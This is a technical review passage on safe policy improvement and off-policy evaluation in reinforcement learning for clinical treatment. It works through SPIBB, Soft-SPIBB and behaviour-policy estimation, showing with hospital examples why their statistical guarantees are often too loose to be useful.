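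Approximate bounds need less data. In the improvement experiments, a bootstrap version, which resamples the data, found improvements with as few as 50 trajectories, though its error rate can exceed δ. It still requires π_b because it resamples the weighted returns. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines resampling with learned models of how states change, and *PERRY* (2025) constructs confidence intervals from real and synthetic data together. Simulating a new policy in a learned model involves no division by π_b, but the result depends on the model being right, and it is most likely to be wrong about rarely given treatments.

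### Copying the doctors where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) avoids importance weights. Its algorithm, SPIBB, estimates an MDP from the records and optimises within it, but can depart from the baseline only where there are enough data.

The algorithm first counts how often each state-treatment pair occurs. For every pair with fewer than N_min occurrences, the new policy must give the treatment with the same probability as the baseline, so π(a | s) = π_b(a | s). In each state, the remaining probability goes to the treatment with the highest estimated Q among those with at least N_min occurrences. The algorithm then recomputes Q for the resulting policy, reassigns the remaining probability, and repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing.

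Suppose a state has 10,000 recorded decisions, in which doctors gave no drug 5,000 times, a low dose 3,000 times, a medium dose 1,500 times and a high dose 500 times. If N_min is 1,000, the high dose keeps its 5% probability, even if it looks terrible in the records, and the other 95% goes to the best of the remaining three options. A variant of SPIBB can reduce the probability of a rare treatment but not increase it. This variant did better in most of the experiments, but Laroche and colleagues could not prove the safety guarantee for it.

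With only two treatments, the rule is stricter. If doctors gave the diuretic fewer than N_min times in some state, SPIBB keeps its probability fixed, so the probability of withholding it is fixed too. SPIBB can therefore change the policy only in states where doctors gave and withheld the drug at least N_min times each.

Counting the pairs and estimating the transitions requires only the records, but copying the doctors' 5% requires knowing that it is 5%. The doctors' probabilities also determine how much probability is left to reassign, and anyone running the finished policy needs them again for each new patient. Evaluation on real records can require them too, because importance weights divide by them. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) tests a related method on intensive care patients with low blood pressure and had to estimate the doctors' policy to compute the importance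 weights for its evaluation.

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB with a known baseline on 100,000 random datasets from a small grid with 25 states and four moves. The baseline had a value of 0.4, and the best possible value was 0.6. Ordinary batch learning beat the baseline on average but did much worse than it in the worst 1% of runs, because of errors in its estimates for rarely tried moves. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs, except with a low threshold on the smallest datasets.

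In another experiment, a policy that moves at random collected the data, while SPIBB still copied the original baseline. SPIBB outperformed the other methods, though it was not completely safe with very little data and a low threshold. Its theory assumes that the policy it copies produced the records, but SPIBB can still work well when a different policy did, at least when the records cover everything.

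### A bound of 10 on a scale of 1

SPIBB's guarantee has the form of the safety criterion, with this tolerance:

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2 / N_min) ln(2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ) ) − G

V_max is the largest possible value, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and treatments, and G is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated MDP. The first term accounts for error in the estimated MDP, so more data per state-treatment pair shrinks this term. G is subtracted because a large estimated gain leaves room for error.

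For the diuretic example, V_max is 1. The formula assumes an infinite, discounted process, so 1/(1 − γ) is usually read as the number of decisions, which is 8 here. Let N_min be 1,000, about half the average count per pair, and let δ be 0.05. The logarithm is then about 50, mostly because of the factor 2^|S|, and the square root is about 0.32. The first term is therefore 4 × 8 × 0.32, or about 10.

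Survival is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, so the estimated gain cannot exceed 1 and ζ is at least 9. At best, then, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that survival under the new policy will be no more than 900 percentage points below survival under the doctors' policy. This is true but rules out no policy, not even one under which every patient died, since survival would then be only 85 points lower.

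A ζ of 9 does not mean the hospital policy is dangerous. The proof has to allow for errors that all go in the harmful direction, accumulate over every step, and occur in an environment where any state can lead to any other. Real errors partly cancel, and patients do not jump between arbitrary states from one day to the next. The grid experiments show that SPIBB can be safe in practice even when its bound is useless, but on a grid one can check the policy by running it. In the hospital, any trust in the policy has to rest on other evidence, because a ζ of 9 is too large for the theorem to support it.

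Raising N_min tightens the bound but allows fewer changes. To bring the first term down to 1, the hospital would need about 103,000 records of a pair before altering it. It has 238,120 decisions in all, so at most two pairs could qualify, and SPIBB could change the policy in at most one of the 60 states. Bringing the first term down to 0.01, or one percentage point of survival, would require an N_min of about a billion. Researchers instead usually pick a small N_min that works in their experiments, then calculate the ζ it implies.

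*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes the most wasteful part of the formula, the factor 2^|S|, which is there because a treatment might lead to any of the |S| states. The proof breaks each transition into a series of yes-or-no questions (does the patient move to state 1? if not, to state 2?), so each step has two possible outcomes instead of |S|. Only the proof changes, not the algorithm. The logarithm becomes ln(8 |S|² |A|² / δ), which lowers the first term in the diuretic example from 10 to 5.5. Replacing the general inequality with one made for yes-or-no outcomes lowers it further, to 4.7.

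That is still nearly five times the whole scale. For a problem with 100 states, four actions and a longer horizon, Wienhöft and colleagues calculate that a tolerance of 0.1 would need over 10 million samples per state-action pair, which they call infeasible in practice. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, still cite the refined version as the best known bound.

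Their own contribution is to use the same data more efficiently. When several state-treatment pairs are known in advance to follow the same transition probabilities, their counts can be pooled, so more pairs reach N_min. They also discard actions that cannot be optimal whatever the unknown probabilities are. On their test problems this improved data efficiency by several orders of magnitude. Pooling suits a robot whose wheels slip equally often on every tile. For patients, it would require knowing that two groups respond identically to a drug, which doctors rarely know. The method still needs the behaviour policy as an input.

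### Small changes instead of none

A pair with 999 records and one with 1,001 hold nearly the same evidence, yet at N_min = 1,000 SPIBB freezes one and lets the other change completely. The algorithm of Nadjahi and colleagues, Soft-SPIBB, replaces the cut-off with a budget. In every state the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(s, a) |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε

where the sum runs over treatments, e(s, a) is an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the pair's count, and ε is the budget. Moving probability towards or away from a rare treatment uses up the budget quickly, while common treatments are cheap to change. In experiments on grids and a navigation task, Soft-SPIBB was both safer and better on average than SPIBB.

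Its simplest guarantee applies to policies that look at least as good as the doctors' in every state when the new policy makes one decision and the doctors make all later ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a policy loses no more than εV_max/(1 − γ). A broader theorem drops that condition but assumes, roughly, that uncertainty does not grow too fast from one step to the next under the doctors' policy. Wienhöft and colleagues report that this assumption rarely holds.

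Unlike SPIBB's bound, the simple guarantee can give the hospital a meaningful number. Limiting the possible loss to one percentage point of survival requires an ε of 0.00125. In a state where doctors gave the diuretic 2,000 times and withheld it 2,000 times, e(s, a) is about 0.09 for each action, and this ε lets the new policy raise the drug's probability from 50% to 50.7%. The constraint applies to the shift from the true π_b. If the hospital has to estimate the 50% from those same 4,000 decisions, the standard error is 0.8 points, which is larger than the allowed shift.

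## Estimating the doctors' policy and evaluating with the estimate

Researchers usually replace the doctors' unknown treatment probabilities with those of a model that predicts the recorded treatment from the recorded state. This can give a good estimate of a new policy's value, but it does not restore the safety guarantee. The theorems assume the true probabilities, and small errors in the estimated ones compound over a patient's stay.

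### Ways to fit the policy

The simplest method is counting. If doctors gave a vasopressor in 30 of the 200 decisions recorded in some state, the estimated probability is 15%. Counting works well for common treatments but not for rare ones. The AI Clinician's training data average about 255 decisions per state. A treatment that doctors choose 1% of the time would appear two or three times per state on average, and not at all in about 8% of states. If it appears once, the estimate is 0.4%, and the patient who received it gets an importance weight two and a half times too large.

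A nearest-neighbour model estimates the doctors' policy without grouping patients into fixed states. For each new patient, it finds the k past patients with the most similar measurements and counts how many received each treatment. The analyst has to choose k and a measure of similarity. A small k makes the estimates noisy, while a large k averages over patients whom doctors would treat differently.

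Logistic regression scores each treatment with a weighted sum of the patient's measurements, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It uses all the data at once, but each measurement can only raise or lower a score at a constant rate. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether blood pressure is below 65, and counts the treatments among patients with the same answers. A random forest averages many such trees. Neural networks can represent almost any pattern, and recurrent ones also process the patient's history step by step, but it is hard to check how they arrive at a probability.

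Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, proposed a network that selects a few real patients from the records as prototypes and computes treatment probabilities from a new patient's similarity to them. A doctor can read the prototypes' charts and judge whether the probabilities are plausible. On sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a version with ten prototypes predicted the exact treatment, out of 25, in 57% of decisions, compared with 62% for an ordinary recurrent network and 38% for logistic regression.

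### How much history the model needs

A doctor's choice depends on what has already happened to the patient, so a model of the doctors' policy needs some summary of the past. Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024), in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, compared summaries in four conditions, including sepsis (20,932 patients). They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a decision in which doctors gave some treatment above one in which they did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

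| Information given to the model (sepsis) | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Current measurements | 82.1% | 84.1% |
| Previous treatment only | 88.0% | 91.1% |
| Both | 91.3% | 94.7% |
| Both, plus running totals over the stay | 91.9% | 95.3% |

A recurrent network that read the full history scored 95.7%, hardly better than the score in the last row. Surprisingly, the treatment given four hours earlier (second row) predicts the next treatment better than all the current measurements together, probably because doctors leave a stable patient's infusions unchanged. It predicted much less well early in the stay and for patients whose condition was changing quickly. A model can therefore score well on average but predict poorly for the patients whose treatment is most in question.

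Matsson's thesis describes a model based on this habit of repeating treatments. It first predicts whether the doctor will change the treatment, then which treatment comes next. This improved predictions for rheumatoid arthritis, where patients often stay on one drug for a long time.

Including the previous treatment also corrects an earlier error in the pooled policy. With doctors A and B, who each stuck to one habit, the pooled policy implied that 25% of patients would get the drug twice, when 41% did. A model that includes the previous treatment estimates that 82% of the patients who got the drug the first time got it again, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives the correct 41%. The weights are then correct even though the records do not name the doctors. In the rheumatoid arthritis data, Matsson and colleagues likewise found that the inverse probabilities, multiplied over successive decisions, grew much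 faster when the model used only a coarse history, which makes the weights larger and the estimates noisier.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose doctors give fluid to 70% of the patients in some state. One model estimates this probability at 70% and another at 99%. Both predict fluid for every patient in that state, so both are 70% accurate. But for a new policy that withholds fluid, each untreated patient gets a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, under the first model and 100 under the second.

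Importance weights therefore need calibrated probabilities. A common check is to group held-out decisions by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with how often doctors gave the treatment. When Matsson and Johansson did this, the recurrent network and a random forest were equally accurate, but the network's calibration error was about 50% larger (0.0056 against 0.0037). Logistic regression had the largest error, 0.0112. These errors look small partly because they are averaged over 25 treatments, most of which are rare.

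Passing this check is necessary for correct weights but not sufficient. If 17% of patients are on vasopressors, a model that assigns every patient a 17% chance passes perfectly, yet nearly all of its weights are wrong. The weights are correct only if the model gives the right probability in each state, and no single state has enough decisions to check that directly.

### The test in sepsis

Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the problem in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, starting with a toy domain in which the behaviour policy was known. A point takes 15 steps on a map, each time moving in one of four directions or staying put, and earns a reward near one corner and a penalty near another. They estimated the policy with varying precision and compared the resulting value estimates with those from the true probabilities. An average error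 of only 0.06 in the probabilities could make the value estimate wrong by more than 50%.

They then fitted four models to sepsis records with 25 treatments. They measured each model's error by the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move between treatments for two policies to agree. The table gives the average distance from a reference policy, by the patient's SOFA score, a measure of organ failure (higher is worse).

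| SOFA score | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.129 | 0.213 | 0.214 | 0.249 |
| 5–9 | 0.152 | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.269 |
| 10–13 | 0.210 | 0.399 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 14–23 | 0.199 | 0.426 | 0.337 | 0.356 |

By this measure, the neural network put 43% of its probability on the wrong treatments for the sickest patients. Some of its predictions were also overconfident, putting nearly all the probability on one treatment where the reference spread it over several.

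Nobody knows the doctors' true policy, so Raghu and colleagues compared the models with what doctors had done for the 150 most similar patients in held-out data. This reference is a nearest-neighbour estimate, so a model that averages over similar patients will tend to agree with it whether or not doctors behave that way. The reference is also noisy enough that even a perfect model would show some error. If doctors chose equally among five treatments, the treatments of 150 neighbours would differ from the true policy by about 0.07 on average. Very sick patients are rare, so their 150 nearest neighbours are probably less similar to them, and some of the increase in error with severity may come from the reference rather than the models.

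A second experiment avoids this problem. Raghu and colleagues divided the patients into two groups, treated the doctors' policy in one group as the "new" policy, and estimated its value from the other group. They then compared the estimate with the first group's actual average outcome. When the division was random, the mean squared error was 2.48 with nearest neighbours and 4.04 with the neural network. When the first group contained only patients who never received vasopressors, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65. This is better evidence for nearest neighbours than the distances are, although it compares only two models. Matsson and Johansson's later comparison left out nearest neighbours, so it does not show which model is best.

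### How small errors multiply

Suppose the true probability of each recorded treatment is 0.5 and the model's estimate is 0.4. Each decision then inflates the importance weight by a factor of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. After eight decisions, the weight is about six times its correct value (1.25⁸). A three-day record in four-hour steps has 18 decisions, which makes the weight about 55 times its correct value.

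Errors that are equally likely to be too high or too low still make the weights too large on average. If the true probability is 0.5 and the estimate is randomly 0.4 half of the time and 0.6 the other half, the average error factor per decision is 1.04, and after eight decisions the weights are 39% too large on average. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves a bound on the bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. It also gives an example in which the bias grows that fast because the estimated probabilities are slightly too low at every step on the way to the reward.

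Many studies reduce the effect of wrong weights with weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. If every weight is six times too large, the error cancels, but it does not cancel if only some patients' weights are wrong. Say the patients who match the new policy are half mild cases, of whom 90% survive, and half severe cases, of whom 50% survive, so that the correct estimate is 70%. If only the severe cases' weights are six times too large, the estimate drops to 56%. If only the mild cases' weights are, it rises to 84%, which looks as plausible as 56%.

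Matsson and Johansson measured the total error in a sepsis simulator, where they could run a new policy and observe its true value. With 15 decisions per patient and a neural network estimating the behaviour policy, weighted importance sampling was off by 0.40 on average on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, which equals 20 percentage points of survival. This error includes ordinary sampling error as well as the effect of wrong probabilities.

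### When estimated probabilities beat the true ones

Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that estimating the behaviour policy from the same data often gave a more accurate value than using the true probabilities or estimating the policy from a separate dataset. This seems to contradict the points above.

For example, a doctor tosses a fair coin to decide which of 100 similar patients get a drug, and 80% of patients survive with it. By chance, 60 get the drug, and 48 of them survive. Using the true probability of 0.5, the estimated number of survivors if everyone were treated is 48/0.5 = 96 out of 100, which is too high. Using the observed frequency of 0.6 corrects for the 10 extra patients who got the drug by chance, and gives the correct estimate of 48/0.6 = 80 out of 100.

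*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows when this holds. For single decisions, dividing by observed frequencies is equivalent to predicting each patient's outcome and using the weights only to correct the prediction, which removes some of the noise. Adding patient characteristics to the model removes more, even if they played no part in the choice of treatment, because it also corrects for chance differences between treated and untreated patients.

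For sequences of decisions they split the mean squared error into two parts. Leaving out some constants,

error = σ²(k)/n + O( (k + 1) C^(2T) / n^(3/2) )

where n is the number of patients, T the number of decisions, k the number of past steps that the behaviour model uses, and C the largest allowed ratio between the target policy's probability of a treatment and the behaviour policy's. The first term is the variance. It is smaller than with the true probabilities, and it falls or stays the same as k rises. The second term limits the bias, which the true probabilities would not have. It shrinks faster than the variance as patients are added, but it can be enormous to begin with. For eight decisions, C^(2T) is about 36 if the doctors agree with the new policy 80% of the time and 65,536 if they agree half of the time. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, estimated policies that used history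 generally had lower total error in large samples and more bias.

The result also depends on assumptions that hospital records may not meet. The family of models must include the doctors' true policy or, if the models are flexible, approach it quickly enough as data accumulate. Every treatment must have some minimum probability in every state, but doctors never give some treatments to some patients. The trajectories must also be independent, and week-long shifts can make them dependent.

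### Why the lower bound does not come back

The high-confidence bound of Thomas and colleagues requires the patients' weighted returns to be independent, with an expected value no higher than V(π). If the analyst estimates the doctors' policy from the same patients, each patient's weight depends on the other patients' treatments, so the returns are not independent. Estimating it from separate patients restores independence but loses the advantage that Hanna and colleagues found, and the expected value can still exceed V(π). A low mean squared error cannot replace these conditions, because it means that errors are small on average, in either direction, while a lower bound has to limit how often the estimate is too high.

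One could get a valid bound by using, in every state, the highest probability of the doctors' action that is consistent with the data. This makes the weights too small, which is safe as long as returns cannot be negative. In the diuretic example, the hospital has about 3,970 decisions in each of its 60 states, and its doctors agree with the new policy 80% of the time. The standard error of that 80% is 0.6 percentage points. The hospital has to use about 82.1% to be 97.5% sure that the true probability is no higher in any of the 60 states. The weight of a patient who matches on all eight days then falls from 6.0 to 4.8.

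For a policy under which 90% of patients would survive, this lowers the expected estimate to 73%, before the hospital subtracts a margin for chance variation in the outcomes. The value to beat is 85%, so an uncertainty of two percentage points in the daily probabilities is enough to prevent the hospital from detecting a five-point improvement in survival. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the data are spread evenly over the states and that the states contain everything relevant.

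### Effective sample size

If the weights are very uneven, a few patients decide the estimate. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

With 100 matching patients of equal weight, the effective sample size is 100. If 99 have a weight of 6 and one has a weight of 600, it is about 4. A small value is a clear warning, as with the 25 matching patients out of 3,855 in the earlier sepsis evaluation.

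A large effective sample size is less reassuring, because it is calculated from the estimated weights. A model that overestimates the probability of rare treatments makes large weights smaller, so the effective sample size rises as the estimate gets worse. The formula also doesn't account for patients who should be in the data but are not. Matsson and Johansson found two prototypes for whom the AI Clinician recommended moderate fluids with a low vasopressor dose. Doctors never gave such patients this combination, so there are no weights for it and the effective sample size doesn't reflect the gap. In the same study, a policy of never giving any drugs seemed to beat the doctors under several models of the behaviour policy, so agreement between models did not protect against a misleading result.

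### Predicting outcomes instead of reweighting

Doubly robust estimators combine weights with a model of outcomes. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over patients of

Q̂(s, π) + w × (R − Q̂(s, a))

where Q̂(s, π) is the predicted outcome under the new policy, Q̂(s, a) the predicted outcome of the treatment that the patient received, R the actual outcome and w the importance weight. The name comes from the fact that, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the behaviour model is right.

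If both models are wrong, their errors multiply. Suppose 90% of patients survive with a drug, but the outcome model predicts 80% and the behaviour model estimates the probability that doctors give it as 0.4 instead of 0.5. Weighting alone then estimates survival at 112.5%, the outcome model alone at 80%, and the combination at 92.5%. The combination is much more accurate for one decision, but this advantage can disappear over many decisions because corrections late in the stay are multiplied by the accumulated weights, which may be six times too large.

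In Raghu and colleagues' two-group experiment, the choice of behaviour model barely changed the error of a doubly robust estimator. With the random division, the error was 2.04 with nearest neighbours and 2.02 with the neural network, and with the division by vasopressor use it was 3.90 for both. Raghu and colleagues say this is because the outcome model dominates. That explanation fits the division by vasopressor use, where the outcome model alone had an error of 3.87, but it fits the random division poorly, because there the outcome model alone had an error of 0.177 and adding the weighted correction raised it to about 2.

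Fitted Q-evaluation drops the weights altogether. It repeatedly applies

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

to the recorded transitions, fitting a regression to the right-hand side each time, until the predictions settle. This is dynamic programming with the new policy's own choices in place of the maximum. It assumes instead that the recorded state is enough to predict what happens next and that the regression is right about treatments doctors rarely gave. The outcome model in Raghu and colleagues' experiment came from a similar procedure. It was accurate when the two groups had received similar treatment, and its error was about 20 times larger when they had not, which is when an evaluation of a new policy matters. The diabetes simulations by Frost and colleagues, where fitted Q-evaluation predicted up to three times the true return, point the same way.

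### Intervals that need no behaviour policy

Some methods compute a confidence interval rather than only a predicted value, without using π_b. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much more or less often each state-treatment pair would occur under the new policy than in the records, instead of multiplying ratios along each trajectory. For this estimate, the number of patients in a state must match the number who would arrive there from earlier states and treatments. This condition involves only the recorded transitions and the new policy. To get an interval, the method reweights the records slightly, within a limit set by the sample size and the confidence level, and takes the lowest and highest values that result.

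CoinDICE does not require known probabilities, but it assumes that the recorded transitions are independent draws, or come from long trajectories whose later states soon depend little on where they started. Hospital stays, however, are short, and a patient's condition on one day depends heavily on the day before. CoinDICE also assumes that a chosen set of features can represent the new policy's Q function. The interval's coverage is guaranteed only as the dataset grows without limit. Dai and colleagues also proved a version for finite samples, but found it conservative and used the large-sample version in their experiments. Over 200 random datasets per setting, the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended in simple games, but less often than intended in a robot arm task with a neural network.

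Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, give a bound that holds for finite samples. Under the true Q function, today's value equals the immediate reward plus tomorrow's discounted value. The researchers consider every function in some class that violates this equation by no more than chance could explain, and report the lowest and highest policy values among them. The true function should be in this set, so the policy's true value should lie between the two. For the true function, they don't need to assume that transitions are independent, which suits medical records better.

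This method assumes that the chosen function class contains the true Q function, instead of requiring π_b. The analyst sets the limits of the class, and the data cannot confirm that they are wide enough. In experiments on two control tasks, a class with fewer features gave narrower intervals, but Feng and colleagues warn that such a class is also more likely to exclude the true Q function.

With realistic amounts of medical data, the guarantee can be as uninformative as SPIBB's. For the diuretic hospital, with its 238,120 decisions and a reward of 1 for survival, Feng and colleagues' general formula allows a violation of about 2. A function that predicts that every patient dies has a violation of at most 0.011, so it stays in the set, and the lower bound on survival is zero. Because a survival probability cannot exceed 1, the allowed violation can be lowered to about 0.009, but the function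 would still pass with any kernel (the measure of similarity between decisions) that treats most pairs as dissimilar.

Another way to do without π_b is to assume a limit on a simulator's errors. Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, learned a policy for gradually turning down heart pumps, along with a simulator that predicts how patients respond. Their lower bound on the policy's value assumes that the simulator's error is small where similar cases are common and grows no faster than some constant times their scarcity. That constant cannot be determined from the records. They tested the policy in the learned simulator, so the test also depends on the simulator's accuracy.

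All of these methods also assume that the recorded state leaves out nothing that influenced both treatment and outcome, as importance weighting does.

### A lower bound for corticosteroids

In *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023) learned a daily policy for giving corticosteroids in sepsis from 3,051 intensive care admissions in Amsterdam. The reward depended on whether the patient died in intensive care. The 95% lower bound on the policy's value was above the average reward under the doctors' decisions. In test data, the policy withheld steroids on 62% of days, compared with 52% for the doctors, and chose the same dose level as the doctors, out of five, on 59% of days.

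The researchers took their bound from Thomas and colleagues, so it depends on the doctors' treatment probabilities, but they don't specify in the main text which probabilities they used. They do describe using a random forest that predicts the doctors' choices to see which variables mattered to the doctors. The forest had an AUC of 0.8, but the main text doesn't report its calibration, and a model with that AUC can still give very inaccurate probabilities.

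The state also left out the steroid dose, and each day counted separately. A patient in the middle of a steroid course is likely to get steroids again the next day. Similarly, the previous treatment was the best single predictor of treatment in the sepsis data of Matsson and colleagues. Treatment probabilities computed from this state alone would therefore be too low for patients who stayed on steroids, and the error would grow with each day.

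The stays also averaged over nine days. If agreement were 59% each day and independent across days, fewer than 1% of nine-day stays would match the policy every day. Agreement on consecutive days is surely correlated, so the true share is higher, but short stays probably dominate the estimate. Bologheanu and colleagues also used the bound to choose the best-performing model, whereas Thomas and colleagues test only one candidate, on fresh patients.

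As further support, the study reports mortality of 22.4% on test days when the doctors' treatment matched the policy's advice, and 28.3% on other days. The same kind of comparison made even random policies look good in the earlier sepsis evaluation. The figures are also inconsistent, because mortality on matching days was 25.9% without steroids and 33.0% with them. The overall rate should fall between those two, but 22.4% is below both. Either the figures come from different sets of days or one of them is wrong.

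Bologheanu and colleagues expected the records to bias their policy towards withholding steroids, because doctors had reserved the drugs for sicker patients. They want the policy validated on other hospitals' data before anyone tests it at the bedside.

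## Safe improvement over an estimated baseline

SPIBB copies the doctors' probabilities instead of dividing by them, so it is less sensitive to errors in estimating them. Suppose doctors give a treatment 5% of the time in some state and the estimate is 4%. An importance weight for that treatment would be 25% too large, while SPIBB would give the treatment 4% of the time instead of 5%.

Simão and colleagues asked whether SPIBB's guarantee still holds when the baseline is an estimate. They had in mind fields such as dialogue systems, pharmaceutical tests and medicine, where the data contain the actions people took but not the policy they followed. They proved a guarantee of the same form as the safety criterion, but with lower confidence and a larger possible loss.

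### The theorem

The estimate is a simple count:

π̂_b(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

where N(s) is the number of recorded decisions in state s and N(s, a) the number in which doctors chose treatment a. If a state never occurs in the records, every treatment gets the same probability, 1/|A|. This default matters in a hospital, because SPIBB copies the baseline wherever data are scarce. A patient who reached such a state would get a treatment at random.

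Now take any algorithm that, given the true baseline, loses no more than ζ with probability at least 1 − δ. If it uses π̂_b instead, then with probability at least 1 − (δ + 2δ′) its loss relative to the true baseline is no more than

ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

R_max is the largest possible reward for one decision, N is the number of trajectories, and δ′ is an additional chance of failure that the analyst chooses. δ′ counts twice because the proof uses the same inequality twice.

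The diuretic hospital has 120 state-treatment pairs, 29,765 patients and eight decisions per stay. With δ = 0.05 and δ′ = 0.025, the guarantee's confidence falls from 95% to 90%. The square-root term is about 0.079, and multiplying it by 2 × 8 gives an added loss of 1.27 on an outcome that runs from 0 to 1. Reducing the added loss to 0.01 would take about 480 million admissions.

The 1.27 is larger than it needs to be because the formula allows for a reward after every decision, while survival counts only once per patient. Repeating the proof for just the last decision of each stay removes the factor of 8 and lowers the added loss to about 0.16. A possible loss of 16 percentage points of survival is still far too much, though one could imagine reducing it. Getting it down to one percentage point would take 7.5 million admissions.

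For comparison, the first term of SPIBB's own ζ was about 10 for this hospital, or 4.7 in the refined version. So in SPIBB's guarantee, not knowing the doctors' policy adds less to the possible loss than not knowing how patients respond to treatment. The opposite is true of Soft-SPIBB's simple guarantee. With a known policy, the hospital could limit its loss to 0.01 by accepting only tiny changes, but estimating the policy adds far more than that.

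N is the number of patients, not decisions, because the decisions in one stay depend on each other. A few very long stays can contain many decisions and still provide little information about how often doctors' choices lead patients into each state. The added loss also grows with the square root of the number of treatments, whereas SPIBB's own bound depends on that number only through a logarithm. With 25 treatments instead of two, the hospital's 1.27 would become 4.4.

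### Two informal steps in the proof

The proof splits the difference between the new policy π and the doctors' policy in two:

V(π) − V(π_b) = [V(π) − V(π̂_b)] + [V(π̂_b) − V(π_b)]

The first bracket is the improvement over the estimated baseline. Simão and colleagues bound it with the algorithm's original guarantee, as if π̂_b had produced the records. Their reason is that π̂_b is the maximum likelihood estimate, so the records are more likely under it than under the true policy.

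That reason is not sufficient. The original guarantee is about a fixed policy and all the datasets it might produce, but π̂_b depends on the one dataset the hospital has. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. The maximum-likelihood estimate of its probability of heads is 60%, which matches the observed frequency exactly but is 10 percentage points above the true probability.

How much this matters for SPIBB depends on the rare treatments. A footnote to Laroche and colleagues' proof requires that the trajectories come from the baseline. SPIBB cannot reliably learn what a rare treatment does, so the proof groups each common treatment with any rare ones that follow it, up to the next common one. The records can be used to estimate where such a group leads only if doctors gave the rare treatments as often as the baseline does, and an estimated baseline gives them slightly more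 or less often. If all treatments were common, each group would be a single decision, and this step of the proof would hold no matter who made the decision. Where rare treatments make up a few percent of decisions, the resulting error is probably small, but it concerns the treatments that SPIBB is designed to deal with.

The second bracket compares the estimated baseline with the true one. A policy's value is the sum, over all state-treatment pairs, of the pair's frequency under that policy times its expected reward. The proof therefore bounds the difference between the two policies' frequencies by comparing each with the frequencies in the records.

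This is routine for the true policy. The records are a random sample of patients treated under that policy, and changing one patient's trajectory shifts the frequencies by at most 1/N, so a standard concentration inequality applies if patients are independent of each other.

The estimated policy did not produce the records, so the inequality does not apply to it. Simão and colleagues argue that the estimate and the frequencies come from the same data and that this "positive correlation" brings them closer together than an independent dataset would. They then reuse the bound that holds for independent data.

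The argument is clearly right for a single decision. If 56 of 100 patients in a state got a drug, the estimate is 56% and matches the records exactly, which a fresh sample of 100 patients would rarely do. Over several decisions the match is imperfect, because the estimate reproduces chance variation in what the doctors chose but not in how the patients' conditions changed. The argument still has support in large samples, where a standard statistical result shows that the gap between a maximum likelihood estimate and a cruder unbiased estimate varies no more than the cruder estimate does. But the theorem covers samples of any size, including small ones, and a positive correlation does not by itself limit how often a large gap occurs. This step is probably true, or nearly so, but the paper does not prove it.

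### Why no setting removes the added loss

If N_min is higher than the count of every state-action pair, SPIBB returns its baseline unchanged. When the baseline is known, this is the doctors' policy, so there is no loss. An estimated baseline, however, may perform worse than the doctors' policy. The loss added by estimating the baseline depends on neither N_min nor Soft-SPIBB's budget ε, so changing them cannot reduce it.

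Simão and colleagues point out that no setting can remove the loss. Otherwise, one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and get a guarantee of doing as well as that policy.

Using fewer states shrinks the added loss, but not by enough. Merging the hospital's 60 states into 10 lowers it from 1.27 to 0.57, and merging them all into one lowers it to 0.30. Coarser states also leave out more of the information the doctors acted on, which the formula does not account for.

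### Soft-SPIBB had no general guarantee to extend

The theorem adds a loss to the guarantee the algorithm already has. Nadjahi and colleagues gave two guarantees for Soft-SPIBB, and the broader one does not hold. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that the main assumption behind that guarantee fails in very ordinary situations, and lists Simão and colleagues among those who had repeated the claim.

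The assumption is that uncertainty does not grow by more than a factor of 1/γ from one step to the next, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose 1,000 patients got a treatment that leads to n equally likely states. Each state has about 1,000/n records, and since error shrinks with the square root of the count, the uncertainty there is about √n times larger. If γ is above 0.71, two possible next states are enough to break the assumption, and a treatment for sepsis can lead to far more than two. In randomly generated problems, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption for any γ above 0.6.

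A corrected version of the algorithm also requires the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the average outcomes that followed each treatment in the records. This restores the simple guarantee, provided those outcomes are independent, and reduces performance only slightly.

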